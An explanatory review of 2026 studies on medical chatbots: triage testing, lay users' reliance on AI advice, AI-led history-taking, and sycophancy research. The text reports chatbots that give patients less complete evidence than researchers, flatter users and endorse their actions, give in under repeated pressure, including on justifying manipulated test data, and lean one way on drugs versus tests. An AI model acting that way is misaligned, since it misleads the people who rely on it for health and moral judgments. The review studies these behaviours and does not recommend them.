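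Who the user claims to be can also affect the answer. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots to find the original studies on 20 medical questions, such as whether weight-loss drugs help people with high blood pressure. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had just published a review of each question, so the researchers had an expert list to compare with. For each question, they changed only the opening of the request, in which the user claimed to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher.

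The chatbots found 36.1% of the studies on Cochrane's list for a patient, 38.6% for a clinician and 42.8% for a researcher. All three users had made the same request in the same words, and the patient had no reason to suspect that someone else would have received more, although a good informant does adapt to the asker and a patient may well want a shorter list. Andow's informant similarly gives some social groups less thorough answers. The user's role had a small effect compared with the choice of chatbot. GPT-5.5 found 63% of the studies, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%.

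Liu, Jin and colleagues also asked each question four times. To compare two answers, they divided the number of Cochrane studies that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If two answers each name nine such studies and share eight, the figure is 8/10, or 0.8. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.8, Claude 0.61 and Gemini 0.56, so a patient who asked Claude or Gemini again would get a noticeably different set of evidence. All three chatbots also favoured large trials. This is often sensible, since large trials give more precise results, but a reader who doesn't know about the preference may think the list is complete.

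### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. This seems to contradict the studies by Kopka and by Weilnhammer, in which chatbots mostly erred towards too much urgency.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the figure to four of the 60 cases that Ramaswamy's team had written. These were the only cases in which going to the emergency department at once was the sole acceptable answer. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The team had produced 16 versions of each case, for example by changing the patient's race or gender, so the four cases made 64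 tests. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were asthma cases.

The prompts were also unlike what a patient would write. They told the model to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that these rules had caused many of the failures, so they tested 17 cases of their own. Five models scored 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% when they received ordinary messages and could answer in prose. On one asthma case, all five models recommended emergency care in all 25 tries when they answered in prose. When they had to choose a letter, the two Claude models still recommended it every time, but GPT-5.2 did so only four times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

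The first version of the paper contained only this study, and its title described the format of the test, "not model capability", as the problem. For the later version, the team added a second study that tested six models on Ramaswamy's 60 cases, changing one thing at a time. An independent doctor checked that the patient-style messages contained the same facts as the originals.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
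|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, the most natural format gave the worst results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance, and the paper's title now includes the words "not only model capability".

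They attribute most of the reversal to how the prose answers were scored. For a diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two AI judges, told to score the main recommendation, classed this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so it counted as a missed emergency. Every prose answer that counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor within that period. When the same models had to answer the same message by picking a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time.

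Their case against the 51.6% figure is strong. A rate that moves between 17% and 50% when only the wording and the form of the answer change shouldn't be cited as the share of emergencies a chatbot misses. Their study doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, though. They couldn't test it because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, where they work. Patients also read the prose and not the letter, so it matters whether a frightened person with no glucose meter would take "be seen today" as the advice and overlook the rest. One doctor examined 23 of the answers and rated 20 as safe, which is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and no other doctor judged it.

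The doctor also disagreed with some of the "correct" answers. One of the asthma patients could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the doctor didn't think this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. The models mostly gave the less urgent answer in every format. If competent doctors disagree about a case, a test that accepts only one answer will mark some reasonable advice as wrong.

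None of these formats lets the chatbot question the patient and get answers before giving advice, as a good informant would. About 37% of the prose answers asked the patient a question, and 60% made their advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, but the test ended there. The man with the headache needed someone to ask how quickly the pain had come on. Testers can't learn whether a chatbot would ask this if the format forbids questions, or how it would use his answer if the test stops after the first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance so that testers can score the whole exchange.

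## Trials in which people rely on AI advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to decide which details to mention and what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 UK adults did both.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. In one of the scenarios that Bean and colleagues used, a 20-year-old gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. This closely resembles the case of the man who rang his neighbour.

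Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

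| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73% | not reported |
| Participants after consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Out of 100 cases, a model could name a relevant condition in about 95. It named one in about 69 in conversations with participants, and the participants wrote one down in fewer than 35. More of the drop came after the model had mentioned the condition than before.

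The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who had a model, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care. Across all groups, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

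People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. This suggests that counting the conditions they named didn't miss much of what they learned. Someone who read "this could be a bleed, go to hospital" might have remembered only to go to hospital, but if that were common, people with a model should have chosen the right level of care more often than the control group.

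### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be "related to stress", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The models made mistakes too. Two gave correct suggestions at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a similar description might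 produce the opposite advice.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This isn't surprising, since people who can tell a likely diagnosis from an unlikely one have less need to ask. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one answered that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

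Exam results would not have predicted the participants' poor performance. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly reached the 60% that a human needs to pass. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used that model got the matching scenario right. The exam leaves out both steps at which participants went wrong, because the question writer has already picked out the symptoms that matter and nobody has to act on the answer.

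Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people perform. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too uniform. Each model faced each scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either every time or never. How often simulated patients succeeded in a scenario was only weakly related to how often real people did, and for naming conditions the two were unrelated.

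### Asking before advising

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced all three that they tested. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. More medical knowledge alone could hardly improve the models' ability to name conditions, because the old models already named them correctly 95% of the time when they had all the facts. More knowledge could help more with the level of care, which the old models got right little more than half the time. Newer models might also be better at finding out what is wrong with the person they are talking to.

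*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first complaint and a description that a clinician could work with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors who had only read the referral letter and questioned the patient reached what turned out to be the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

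Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that begin with a harmless-sounding or very brief message. In one, the patient writes that he is throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. Only later does he mention that he has a "sugar problem" and skipped his injection, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis. They ran each case once on each of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, no model began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication.

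The models evidently had the medical knowledge, because once the patient mentioned the missed insulin, all three recognised the danger and told him to get urgent care. They also readily asked questions when the complaint sounded alarming, as "chest hurt" did.

A short instruction to ask first and advise afterwards stopped the premature advice in all 12 conversations, but it didn't reliably get the chatbot to ask the right question. In another version of the test, an AI model played the patient and answered only what the chatbot asked. The diabetes came up in one of the three vomiting conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. But a long car ride, which suggested a possible blood clot in a patient with a sore calf, came up every time.

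Four cases with one run each can't show how often this happens, and the patients were scripts or simulations, which Bean and colleagues found to be poor stand-ins for people. But the results cast doubt on whether better models have solved the problem. If the man with the headache asked about ibuprofen, he might still get a sound answer that covered only ibuprofen.

### Users with medical training

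Some trials have found large benefits. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students three written cases to diagnose. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who could use only books and websites. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did slightly better than the model alone (71.6%).

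The students' success may not be due only to their medical knowledge, because they also had a much easier conversation to conduct. The researchers gave them a standard prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and made them start again if they left anything out, so they couldn't lose information the way Bean's participants did. They also attempted each case without the model first, so they had two tries and spent considerably longer on it.

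In one of the cases, a 20-year-old woman had had rheumatoid arthritis for four months. In the ChatGPT group, 73.5% of the students recognised it before they consulted the model, but only 52.9% had the right answer afterwards. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Two students who had it right asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their own diagnosis. Knowledge didn't always protect the students from the model's error, but it helped these two question the wrong diagnosis, which Bean's participants could seldom have done.

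Before the students used the model, their confidence helped predict which of their answers were right. Afterwards it no longer did, although it roughly matched their accuracy on average.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested more experienced users and a newer model. Their 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists. Participants without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions did so 57.5% of the time, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

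The researchers had prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance, so these doctors didn't have to describe anything to the model. Even so, when a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor adopted the correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. Expertise seems to protect users well against bad suggestions, at least in their own specialty, but it helps them much less in accepting good ones. They turn down many, as the dermatologists who checked CORA's citations did.

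The trials that Bentegeac and colleagues compare with their own gave mixed results. In Goh and colleagues' trial, adding a model to doctors' usual resources made no significant difference to their performance, although the model alone did much better than doctors with or without it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors in a lower-middle-income country scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it, after a course on how to use AI. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

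### Systems that lead the conversation

If patients don't know what to mention, an AI system can lead the questioning, as Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) does. It takes a history, keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses that list to choose its questions. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarises the history and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.

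In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis, and AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases. Clinicians who didn't know which diagnoses were AMIE's rated them as similar in quality to the doctors', though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

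This is much better than the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the models in Bean's trial named a relevant condition, and these patients had real symptoms. But AMIE ran on a later model, and the cases were different. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The patients' doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses later used to judge it. A doctor, rather than the patient, then chose from the list. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the questioning contributed.

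Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating it in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They offered help preparing for a doctor's appointment to 5,960 American adults who used a Google health app. Some got a plain chatbot, and others got an agent that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. As with the AI tutors in Turkey, both versions used the same model and differed only in their instructions.

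Among people who answered the survey, 73.8% of those who used the agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Agent users were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4%, compared with 67.1%). Clinicians who reviewed the conversations without knowing the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the agent's sessions, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's.

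So a system that leads the conversation can do better than one that waits for the patient to lead, even with no extra medical knowledge. But these figures are ratings, and nobody measured whether the appointments went better. Most people never took up the offer, only 802 remained in the analysis, and there was no group without AI. Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians', so neither is a safe substitute for the other, and a patient may feel well prepared without having had the conversation a doctor would have wanted for her.

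None of these trials varied both the user's knowledge and who led the questioning, so they can't settle which matters more.

The difference is probably due in large part to whether the model got complete information, since the students, the kidney specialists and AMIE's patients all had help providing it and Bean's participants didn't. The user's knowledge seems to matter more for rejecting wrong suggestions. Neither complete information nor the user's knowledge ensures that people accept the right suggestions. A clearer test would be to give patients and doctors the same model, with and without structured questioning, and score their decisions.

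### Advice that leans one way

A chatbot can also affect care when a doctor makes the final decision. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked appointments online with certain doctors, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot. The analysis covered 11,666 visits to these doctors.

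Patients with the link to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of about 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from about 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If the link had no effect on patients who ignored it, the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17) among those who used it.

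The conversations suggest why. Patients brought up ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 59% of its replies. It usually attached a warning, including in about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. Tests also have drawbacks, such as their cost and the chance of a false alarm, but when the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Even if everything it said was true, a patient could come away with a lopsided view of what to ask the doctor for.

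Chen and colleagues think the pattern reflects the interests of AI developers, who could be sued if a drug their model recommended did harm, but don't pay for unnecessary tests. They gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, all of which also recommended tests much more freely than drugs. Depending on the model, 10% to 56% of drug mentions were recommendations without any caution, so the medical evidence alone can't determine how cautious a model is. This doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits is the reason, since developers might instead worry about people treating themselves with leftover antibiotics.

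It is also unclear whether the lean was bad for patients. Overprescribing is well documented in Chinese hospitals, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. Total spending didn't change significantly, and patients with the link were, if anything, slightly less likely to return within two weeks. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, those with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

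The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. As with the mothers who were doctors themselves, what patients knew affected what their doctors did, but here the patients passed on a chatbot's leanings as well as its information.

### Agreeing with the user

The chatbot in Sichuan had the same bias with every user. Chatbots can also be biased towards what the user already thinks. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

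Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their examples, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

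In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit voters aren't an authority on ethics, but a source that clears about half of the people they blame isn't much help to someone trying to find out whether they behaved badly.

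Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic version, which had only the user's account of the conflict, was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

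Participants nevertheless rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for recognising dependable sources, because if agreement makes a source seem trustworthy, people will tend to choose sources that tell them what they already believe. Companies also train models partly on users' feedback, so a preference for agreement can make later models agree with users more.

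The experiment can't show that people would have been better off without AI, because everyone talked to a chatbot. It also can't show who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some who became surer of themselves may have been correct.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking for a few minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

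The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas simply reinforcing their views should have moved them further apart. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

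One explanation is that users learned something from the other 38% of the considerations and from the facts the chatbot supplied. They may also expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its support, as the homeowner does with the roofer. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, decisions converged less but still didn't move further apart than they would have without AI. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests a limit to the preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues found.

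The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can easily be worse than franker advice but better than none. The subject probably matters too, since people have less self-respect at stake in a tax calculation than in a quarrel with a friend, and a chatbot can offer more facts about tax.

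Current models differ greatly in how sycophantic they are. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the attitude implied in the user's message. A score of zero means the user's attitude makes no difference. Among the flagships of the 18 models tested, scores ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Every model went along with dubious claims much more readily when the user gave it an instruction than in ordinary conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

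How people access a model also matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models' replies to the same prompts in their chat apps and through the interfaces that software developers use. Researchers usually test models through the developer interfaces, so their figures may not reflect what people see in the apps.

Most of these measurements also use a single question, but a user who dislikes an answer can keep pressing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users who push back over five messages. In one scenario, a worried employee wants help to justify manipulating test data before a performance review. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give way. Ordinary users would probably see this less often, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept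 one that another model had already failed.

Pulipaka and colleagues also scored how the models treated users' feelings. A user whose friends have just humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat needs to hear that it is round, but a good reply also acknowledges the humiliation. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, the models gave in to users less often but became colder and more dismissive.
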